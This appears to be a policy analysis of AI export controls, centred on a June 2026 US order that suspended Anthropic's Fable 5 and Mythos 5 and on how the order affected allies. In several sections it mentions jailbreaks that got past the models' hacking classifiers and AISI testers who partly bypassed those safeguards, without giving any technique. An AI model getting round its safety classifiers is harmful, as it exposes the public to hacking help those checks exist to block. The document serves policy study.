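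Even if the EU added model weights to its control list, most allies would probably still receive them. An EU general authorisation, EU001, lets exporters send most listed items to Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and a few other countries without an individual licence. Unless the EU excluded weights from EU001, a developer in Paris could send them to Tokyo after some paperwork. France could not easily block transfers to Germany, because nearly all dual-use items move freely within the EU.

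The EU's definition of an export allows the same dispute about hosted access. It includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. That clearly covers letting someone in Canada download a file from a server in Paris, but less clearly covers letting them send prompts to a model on that server.

Japan comes closest to the American rule on deemed exports. Since 2022 its controls have covered sharing sensitive technology with some people who live in Japan, such as a researcher paid by a foreign government. Japan's controls depend on the person's ties, whereas the American rule depends on nationality. Sharing technology with the French engineer in a Tokyo office would probably fall outside Japan's controls if she worked only for her Japanese employer.

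### The Wassenaar Arrangement and matching controls

Many entries on these national lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has met since 1996 to agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. Members negotiate common lists, but the arrangement is not a treaty, and each state puts the lists into its own law and decides its own licence applications. All the G7 countries and Russia are members, but China is not.

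To add model weights, government experts would first have to agree on a technical description, such as closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All 42 states would then have to accept it, so Russia could block it alone. Russia has an obvious reason to do so, since Western governments would use the new entry against it. Members have struggled to agree on significant additions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Removing Russia from the group would not solve the problem, because the remaining members would still have to agree unanimously on controls for a technology that changes every few months.

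Some members have therefore agreed on controls among themselves and enacted them separately, most clearly for quantum computers. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, among others, adopted closely matching controls. Several of these countries control computers with at least 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a low error rate. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and some chip-making equipment to the EU's common list, although Wassenaar had not adopted all of these entries.

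To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent controls on the same items, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a licence exception in September 2024, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that had done so. A company in such a country could receive an American quantum computer without an individual licence. Countries did not need Russia's agreement to adopt the controls, and a government that was not ready could adopt them later.

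The G7 could use this method for model weights, with 4E091 as a first draft. But several countries build quantum computers, so each had its own technology to control, while nearly all closed frontier models are American. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada publish the weights of their leading models, so an exemption for open weights would leave those models uncontrolled. A matching law in either country would therefore restrict very little at first, and its main benefit to that country would be a licence exception for American weights.

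## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two AI models without adding them to a control list or issuing a public rule, and no allied country had a matching control. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after the company had strengthened a safeguard and promised closer cooperation.

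### Three days on the market

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. According to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, passed questions about hacking and most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had no such safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use its models to find and fix flaws in important software.

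The classifiers were therefore an important barrier between the public and Mythos 5's hacking ability, but Anthropic had also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it looked for patterns of misuse afterwards. Researchers at Amazon reported a *jailbreak*, or a way round such safeguards, for Fable 5. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company first, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026). On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with American officials. People familiar with the talks said he was worried about frontier models in general, not only Anthropic's.

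At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

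The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address in Chicago, for example, does not show whether a customer is an American citizen or a French student on a visa. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users that night.

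American officials may have wanted this result. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that they meant to force a complete withdrawal while they assessed the models, and were not trying to target Britain or Europe. That would explain the remedy, which otherwise seems odd because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

### From the shutdown to the withdrawal

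Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, the day the Evian summit opened. Lutnick reportedly joined part of the talks from France. Rose, Rinke and Payne reported for Reuters that several delegates raised the ban with him at the summit dinner that evening and discussed an exemption for "trusted partners". The summit ended on 17 June with the ban still in place. Britain had also been lobbying for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

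The first relaxation, on 26 June, favoured American organisations. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that every organisation on the list was American. The French government's cybersecurity staff therefore could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed company could. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

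The export controls on Fable 5 lasted four days longer than those on Mythos 5, although Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. The government could choose who used Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so preventing its misuse depended on whether those safeguards worked.

The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The table shows who could use what without an individual licence.

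| | 9–12 June | After the first letter | After the second letter, 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, in any country | Fable 5 | Neither | Neither | Fable 5 |
| Listed American organisations | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if in Glasswing | Neither | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Glasswing members abroad | Both | Neither | Neither | Fable 5; Mythos 5 still under discussion |

As the last row shows, not everyone regained access when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

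*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. The company's own, longer list included promises to give American agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, report serious jailbreaks promptly, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refused more harmless requests from programmers.

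None of these promises was made to an allied government. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American law requires such approval, and the president's executive order of 2 June had made government review voluntary.

The dispute also produced a draft standard, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that Anthropic began developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would have given Anthropic and the government a shared way to describe Amazon's finding in June, though they could still have disagreed about what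 score justifies taking a model off the market.

### The legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his first letter, an "is informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second was § 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials require a licence when they see an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

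The second ground fits the government's stated fear but doesn't explain why the order covered Canada and Japan as well as China. Officials could reply that a Chinese agency might open an account through any country. But Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The department has normally sent such letters to stop sales to particular customers, often chip buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

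Mayer Brown considered two other steps new. The department treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only a model's weights. It also treated use over the internet as an export, contrary to its own published opinions on cloud computing.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. It is still unsettled whether the United States can already require a licence for hosted access, which is the legal question that matters most to allies.

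The decision also bypassed the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department would have been the most likely of the three to raise the effect on allies.

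### What each side said

The government gave only a short public explanation for the order. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, but he gave no details. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" with Jassy but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised concerns.

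Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak "narrow" and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model under the standard applied to Fable 5.

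Both sides had interests at stake. The government was in litigation with Anthropic over another matter, and Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June it said only that Fable 5 had found flaws. On 30 June it added that, in one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said it had since tried eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, Amazon's jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that other models didn't already offer.

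Some of the evidence for Anthropic's view comes from inside the Commerce Department, but only through people on Anthropic's side or close to the matter. Sources told the Financial Times that agencies in the department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch. Anthropic later reported that researchers at one of those agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

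The government's best argument would hold even if this jailbreak were minor. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official who believed that, and who thought Mythos 5 was as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested, might reasonably want to pause the release at the first sign of weakness. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product like a weapon. But this reasoning supports a pause for everyone, with a public explanation, better than it supports a ban on foreigners.

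Critics suspected the order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk. The order did not cover comparable models from OpenAI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, linked the order to his quarrel with Anthropic, writing that "every passing day" proved him right.

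The administration denied any connection, and some facts support that denial. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and government agencies kept using the company's models. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. However, that request came before OpenAI's launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties three days after launching its models. The quarrel may have affected how harshly officials acted, even if it was not the reason they acted.

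### What the British tests counted for

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested both models before their release. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it was one of a handful of organisations with such access, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The British institute's testers had already found weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic published their interim findings in the system card, a technical report that accompanied the launch. Within hours, they had got past the safeguards for some single questions about hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably make it complete a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

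Anthropic had disclosed this progress at launch. Three days later, in its statement on the order, it named Britain's AISI among its testers and said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. That was accurate, but the statement did not mention how much progress AISI had made.

What happened to the model depended more on who received the evidence than on how strong it was. Judging by Anthropic's descriptions, AISI's results look at least as worrying as Amazon's, but they did not delay the release because AISI tests models by agreement and has no power to block them. Amazon's finding reached a government that claimed this power and used it within hours.

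Britain gained something from the tests. The minister said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to prepare. The tests also gave Anthropic an independent warning about its safeguards. But Britain received no exemption from the order. It applied to most of AISI's staff, because they are foreigners under American law, and probably interrupted their work on the same problem that worried the American government.

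One peer asked the government to give AISI a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches in the United Kingdom, but the minister did not offer one. With such a power, AISI might have kept Fable 5 off the British market on 9 June. It could not have restored access after 12 June, because British law cannot make an American company supply a model that American law forbids it to export.

### Warning and effects abroad

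There is no public evidence that Washington warned its allies. The European Commission said after the order that it was assessing the implications. The British minister said her government was "in touch" with the Americans and monitoring the situation. In The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, a White House official claimed "an open line of communication with our allies" but did not say that anyone had used it before 12 June. Allies probably learned of the order when Anthropic announced it. The University of Surrey says users in allied countries lost access "without warning".

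Nobody appears to have measured what those users lost, and the available figures show only how many people and organisations the order could have affected. Before June, 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes Americans and probably many people who had not tried the model in its first three days.

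The practical loss was probably modest for most users. They had not had long to build anything on Fable 5, and they could still use Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until that week. Companies whose software called Fable 5 automatically would have had to switch to another model.

The loss could have been greater for security teams, because Mythos 5 was meant to help them find flaws before attackers did. Helen Toner, of the research centre CSET, said this was exactly when allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and DW later reported more than 170 signatories. But Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If that included Mythos Preview, existing partners abroad still had access to a model that AISI had found to be about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

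Some Europeans had no access before the order; Reuters reported that no European bank had yet received Mythos. Accounts differ on whether the EU itself had access. The Financial Times wrote that the European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, while Reuters described the EU as still seeking it. Chatham House says that Anthropic offered access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

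### Since June

In June, the United States showed that it can cut its allies off from a frontier model in one evening, even after its own officials and an allied institute have tested the model. The case provides much less evidence about the damage a lasting ban would do, because most users could wait 18 days or use an older model. It is also unclear whether the US government would treat another company the same way, since it was already fighting Anthropic in court.

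No second order appears to have become public by early December 2026, although "is informed" letters can stay confidential. The government may not need many more, because the June order gave developers good reason to agree when it asks them to limit a release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the voluntary process.

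Access can also narrow without any known order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It had let American organisations, but not AISI, test the model beforehand, according to a Financial Times report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have the model either. Only selected American organisations could use it that month, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, whereas Glasswing members abroad had been able to use Mythos 5 on its release day.

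## How one ally's export control divides the others

The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes that the June order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Their governments responded separately. Britain lobbied Washington for an exemption, Macron approached the developers, and the EU asked for guarantees while joining an American supply-chain alliance. The same control can divide allies because they start with different access to the model and different alternatives to it.

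### Why a government might include its allies

A government acting alone can move quickly. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect the evening it arrived, whereas G7 ministers had needed months to agree on a passage about AI and energy. If a model could help criminals break into payment systems, waiting for seven governments to agree would be irresponsible. But the need for speed explains only why Washington did not consult its allies first. When Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, he could have included a few allied cybersecurity agencies, but he chose only American organisations.

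A faster process could also be public. Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, once it knows which technical features worry it. Developers and allies would then know which models the department meant to cover.

Officials may also hold evidence that they cannot publish. Just Security noted that the government had released neither the order nor its reasons. But secrecy is a poor reason to withhold evidence from Britain and Canada, which share intelligence with the United States, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. It is a better reason not to brief France, Germany, Italy and Japan, which are outside the alliance, although all four can exchange secrets with the United States in other ways.

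A rival might also get the technology through a friendly country. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason for its November chip rule, which is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau also cited the risk of diversion when it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to five specific countries outside the G7: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

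Models may leak more easily than chips. A Chinese agency needs a shipping route to get chips but only an account to use a hosted model. It can open that account as easily in Paris as in Jakarta, or in Chicago through a front company. Checking who customers really are would therefore do more to stop leaks than excluding all French and Japanese citizens.

In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing computing capacity as well as security, according to TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A government that wants to reserve scarce capacity for its own agencies has as much reason to limit American companies as allied ones, because a bank in Ohio uses as much capacity as a bank in Munich.

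### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American officials also fear that Chinese companies are using distillation to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made the accusation in April, after OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the problem with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Washington was therefore asking other countries for help against distillation only weeks before it cut off its allies.

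CyberScoop reported that in September three American security agencies went further and wrote that distillation formed "the core" of six Chinese companies' AI strategy. The agencies said the companies had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models. The Chinese embassy had denied the earlier accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously.

The two sides disagree about whether distillation is theft and how much it matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that the distilled models' abilities would last, because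 developers were getting better at detecting distillation.

Cutting off allies is a clumsy way to stop distillation. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges is about a thousand tokens each, the length of an ordinary chatbot conversation, so a developer has to find the culprits by noticing that many accounts are working together. Users' nationalities help little with that. Developers seem able to do some of this themselves. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the new chip rules, were helping to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5. It doesn't show how much the blocks would have achieved alone. Neither of the legal grounds that Lutnick cited in June concerned distillation, so distillation is at most a reason for some future control.

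### Dependence on one supplier

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a country gains the power to cut others off from economic networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because people want to connect where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or exclude its opponents (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

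Hosted models allow both effects. The June order used the chokepoint, and the panopticon is possible because a developer can see what its customers ask. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and American authorities could seek such records through the courts.

However, a bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas Fable 5 is no more useful to a German bank when a French bank also has it. American developers lead because they train better models, so a good enough rival could win customers one at a time. That should make the chokepoint easier to escape than SWIFT, if someone can build the rival.

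Critics of the theory have asked how long such power lasts. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, contributors debated whether using a chokepoint drives others to build a way round it. Lars Gjesvik's *Private Infrastructure in Weaponized Interdependence* (2023) drew attention to the companies that own the hubs, whose interests may differ from their government's. Anthropic, for example, had good reason to press for the order's withdrawal because it wanted its foreign customers back.

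In *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, Reiners (2026) argued that Europeans had overreacted. He described the order as a hasty response to a jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had, and argued that Washington could coerce its allies with less harm to its own most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but losing access to a model harms an ally just as much when no one intended coercion.

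The fear also predates June. ECFR's *Get over your X*, a think-tank plan online by March 2026, opens with an imagined executive order allowing the US president to shut off cloud services and AI applications to foreigners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud market, while European companies' share has halved since 2017, to roughly 15%, according to CER. A European model that runs on an American company's servers would therefore still depend on Washington to some extent.

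### Unequal access before the order

Allies lost different things in June because Anthropic had given them access to its restricted Mythos models at different times. It began in April by giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight European national cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and that the BSI had not been able to test the model. Britain's AISI had already tested it. The Next Web notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

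Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the American government and others. The new partners, not all of them government bodies, included organisations from every other G7 country, according to a Financial Times list repeated in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*.

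| Member | Known access to Mythos Preview before 12 June |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AISI tested it in the spring; other organisations joined in June |
| Canada | The government, through its cyber security centre, from June |
| Japan | The government and some financial institutions, from June |
| Germany | BSI had no access in April; unnamed organisations joined in June |
| France and Italy | Unnamed organisations joined in June |
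| EU | Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly joined in June |

Canada's AI minister confirmed to Global News that his country had access to Claude Mythos. The evidence on ENISA is less clear. TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* cites the Financial Times as saying that ENISA was among the organisations with access, but the agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

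Another developer can partly fill the gap. While the EU was waiting for Mythos, OpenAI agreed to give it GPT-5.5, which AISI thought might be the strongest it had tested on one measure of hacking ability (TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*). A second American supplier protects a European agency if Anthropic withholds a model, but much less if the Commerce Department restricts exports.

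### Evidence that only some allies have

Early access also determines which allies can judge an export control for themselves. In June AISI knew from its own tests how far it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. An Italian ministry without such tests had to choose between Anthropic's account and the American government's, and the government had published no evidence. Two allies could reasonably disagree about the order because one had tested the model and the other hadn't.

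Britain's advantage may not last. The Financial Times reported that after Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, British officials feared that American developers more widely would turn protectionist. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute predicted more such exclusions. He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that foreign institutes relying on early access to American models could appear to be trying to govern those models from abroad.

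One withheld model is weak evidence for that, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. Still, each institute depends on separate decisions by a few companies, so two allies can have different evidence about the same model even if neither government chose this.

### Separate bargains

Japan negotiated its access to Mythos Preview with the US Treasury. Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, told reporters on 2 June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised access "in about two weeks" and had largely kept that promise in the third week (Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). She had argued that banks should get access first because of the large volume of instant transactions between the two countries. She also guessed that an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes had made coordination harder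 for the Americans.

Ten days later, the order gave Japan no special treatment. Japan probably kept access to Mythos Preview, but the agreement with Bessent did not cover Mythos 5.

Macron approached AI companies as well as the other leaders. He discussed options for European access with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and planned meetings with Meta and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Developers cannot lawfully provide access that the Commerce Department forbids, so these talks could help mainly with models not subject to export controls. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). If that meant running its models in European data centres, American law would still apply to the weights.

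At the summit, von der Leyen argued that sharing was in Europe and America's "mutual interest" because their companies already use each other's technology, The National reported. In negotiations over Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, the EU had bargaining power over its own export controls but not over access to American technology. Reiners writes that France dropped its objections to EU membership after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, also wanted guarantees of access to American chips and models, but did not get them.

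ASML makes machines that no American company can replace, but Europe has no comparable leverage over frontier models. When allies bargain separately, what each one gets therefore depends on what it can offer. Separate bargaining also weakens the group, because a government that has won its own exemption has less reason to use its influence to seek one for everybody.

### Money for substitutes

French and German politicians responded to the order by calling for European alternatives. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI controlled by others to infrastructure that others can unplug, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The same article reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to work with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, and that Mistral was in talks to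 raise $3.5 billion.

The order also undercut the American AI exports programme. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that the programme offers consortia of companies financing support, preferential licences and help in winning foreign contracts. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the shutdown could discourage foreign buyers from relying on American AI in the long term. The administration applied similar reasoning to China in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips because it feared that Chinese customers would otherwise buy from Huawei.

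Spending on substitutes can divide allies if each government backs its own company, or if only some can afford to. Choosing a Chinese open-weight model is cheaper but raises the security questions that common standards were supposed to address. Reiners thinks the attraction "may prove irresistible" because these models are cheap to run and, in his view, perform comparably to American ones. He overstates their quality, since the best were well behind Fable 5 in June, but they could still be good enough for a tax office that mainly needs to summarise letters.

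### Nationality and discrimination law

A control based on nationality can also require an employer to break its own country's law. If Anthropic had found a way to block only foreigners, an American at a London bank could have used Fable 5 while her British colleague could not. Britain's Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, and obeying a foreign government's order is not an obvious defence to a discrimination claim. The nationality checks that Greenberg Traurig thought companies might need could also lead to complaints.

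The conflict would be worse in the EU if Washington exempted only some member states. EU law bars employers from treating workers differently because they come from another member state, so a company in Paris could not easily give a model to its French staff and withhold it from its Polish staff. Such a split is realistic, because the American rule of January 2025, which BIS later rescinded, put ten EU countries in a favoured group for advanced chips and left out the other 17.

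American employers face a similar problem. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of discriminating against some non-citizens in its export compliance checks. Earlier, workers had filed human-rights complaints against Canadian defence companies because American arms rules excluded them for also holding another nationality. In 2011 the State Department introduced an exemption that let foreign companies screen such workers for security risks instead of excluding them.

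No employer is known to have faced this conflict over the June order, because Anthropic shut out Americans as well. Such a conflict would become more likely if developers could reliably check users' nationality.

### When should an ally give up the American model?

Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to an ally, and a substitute that nobody can switch off is worth 70. If the American model is suddenly cut off, the ally loses the 100 and suffers another 200 in disruption. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, the American model is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 200*p* on average, or 100 − 300*p*. The ally should keep it only if that is more than 70, which means *p* must be below 10%.

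Suppose Japan has an assurance and thinks *p* is 5%, while France has none and thinks *p* is 20%. The American model is then worth 85 to Japan and 40 to France, so Japan keeps it and France switches to the substitute, although they would value each model the same if they agreed on *p*. Afterwards Japan will care more about common tests for American models, and France may prefer public money for its own models.

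The ally's third option is to use the American model and pay 10 a year to keep the substitute ready, so that it can switch at once after a cut-off and still get 70. This is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 70*p* − 10, or 90 − 30*p*.

| Chance of a cut-off | American model alone | Substitute alone | American model with the substitute ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| 5% | 85 | 70 | 88.5 |
| 10% | 70 | 70 | 87 |
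| 20% | 40 | 70 | 84 |

Keeping a backup is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 4% and 67%. Japan and France would then both keep one, so cheap backups would remove the disagreement that different assurances had caused. The cost of 10 is optimistic if someone still has to pay to train the substitute.

The numbers are invented, and the assumed damage is much larger than anything known from June. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, and most users had an older model to fall back on. If a year with a cut-off is still worth more than 70, the ally should stay, however high *p* is. A single figure for a whole country also hides differences between users. A hospital that depends on one model for urgent work could lose far more than a ministry that uses it for translation.

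Nobody knows *p* either, and one known order is too little evidence to estimate it. It may also depend on what allies do. Washington might hesitate to cut off customers who could easily leave, or it might care less about them once they had left. The substitute is also risky, since European developers need American chips too.

### The precedent of chip-making tools

The United States had already imposed export controls before its allies once, and then persuaded them to follow. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. American toolmakers immediately complained that Chinese factories could buy from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan instead. After months of talks, the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began controlling some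 of ASML's machines on 1 September, almost 11 months after the American rule.

Japan and the Netherlands each wrote their own rules instead of copying the American text. Japan's rule did not name China, and the Dutch government drew up its list under national powers, without a common EU decision. In December 2024, when the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it thought had suitable controls. The first American move caused friction, but the allies ended up with roughly compatible rules and got an exemption in return.

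The chip-tool controls were aimed at China, and Washington needed help from the Dutch and Japanese governments because their companies could have undone the policy. By contrast, allies were among the customers shut out by the June 2026 order, and Washington could make it work without their help because none of them had a closed frontier model that could have replaced Fable 5. The earlier case suggests that allies gain influence over American controls when they supply something the controls depend on, which gives the EU and Japan more say over chips than over models.

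### What the allies did after June

Much of what looks like a response to the order had started earlier.

| | After 12 June | Already under way |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Joined Pax Silica on 23 June; in autumn, sought a closer partnership with Canada | Tech Sovereignty Package, 3 June; InvestAI, a €200 billion investment plan, 2025 |
| France | Dropped its objection to Pax Silica; sought access from American developers | Military agreement with Mistral, January 2026 |
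| Germany | Asked Washington for close coordination on access | BSI's talks with Anthropic, April |
| Italy | No distinct national measure | Up to €1 billion for AI and related investment, under its 2025 AI law |
| United Kingdom | Sought an exemption | Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, 2025 |
| Japan | No distinct national measure | Access agreed with the US Treasury; about ¥1 trillion planned for domestic AI |
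| Canada | Sought a closer partnership with the EU | C$2 billion plan for domestic computing power, 2024 |

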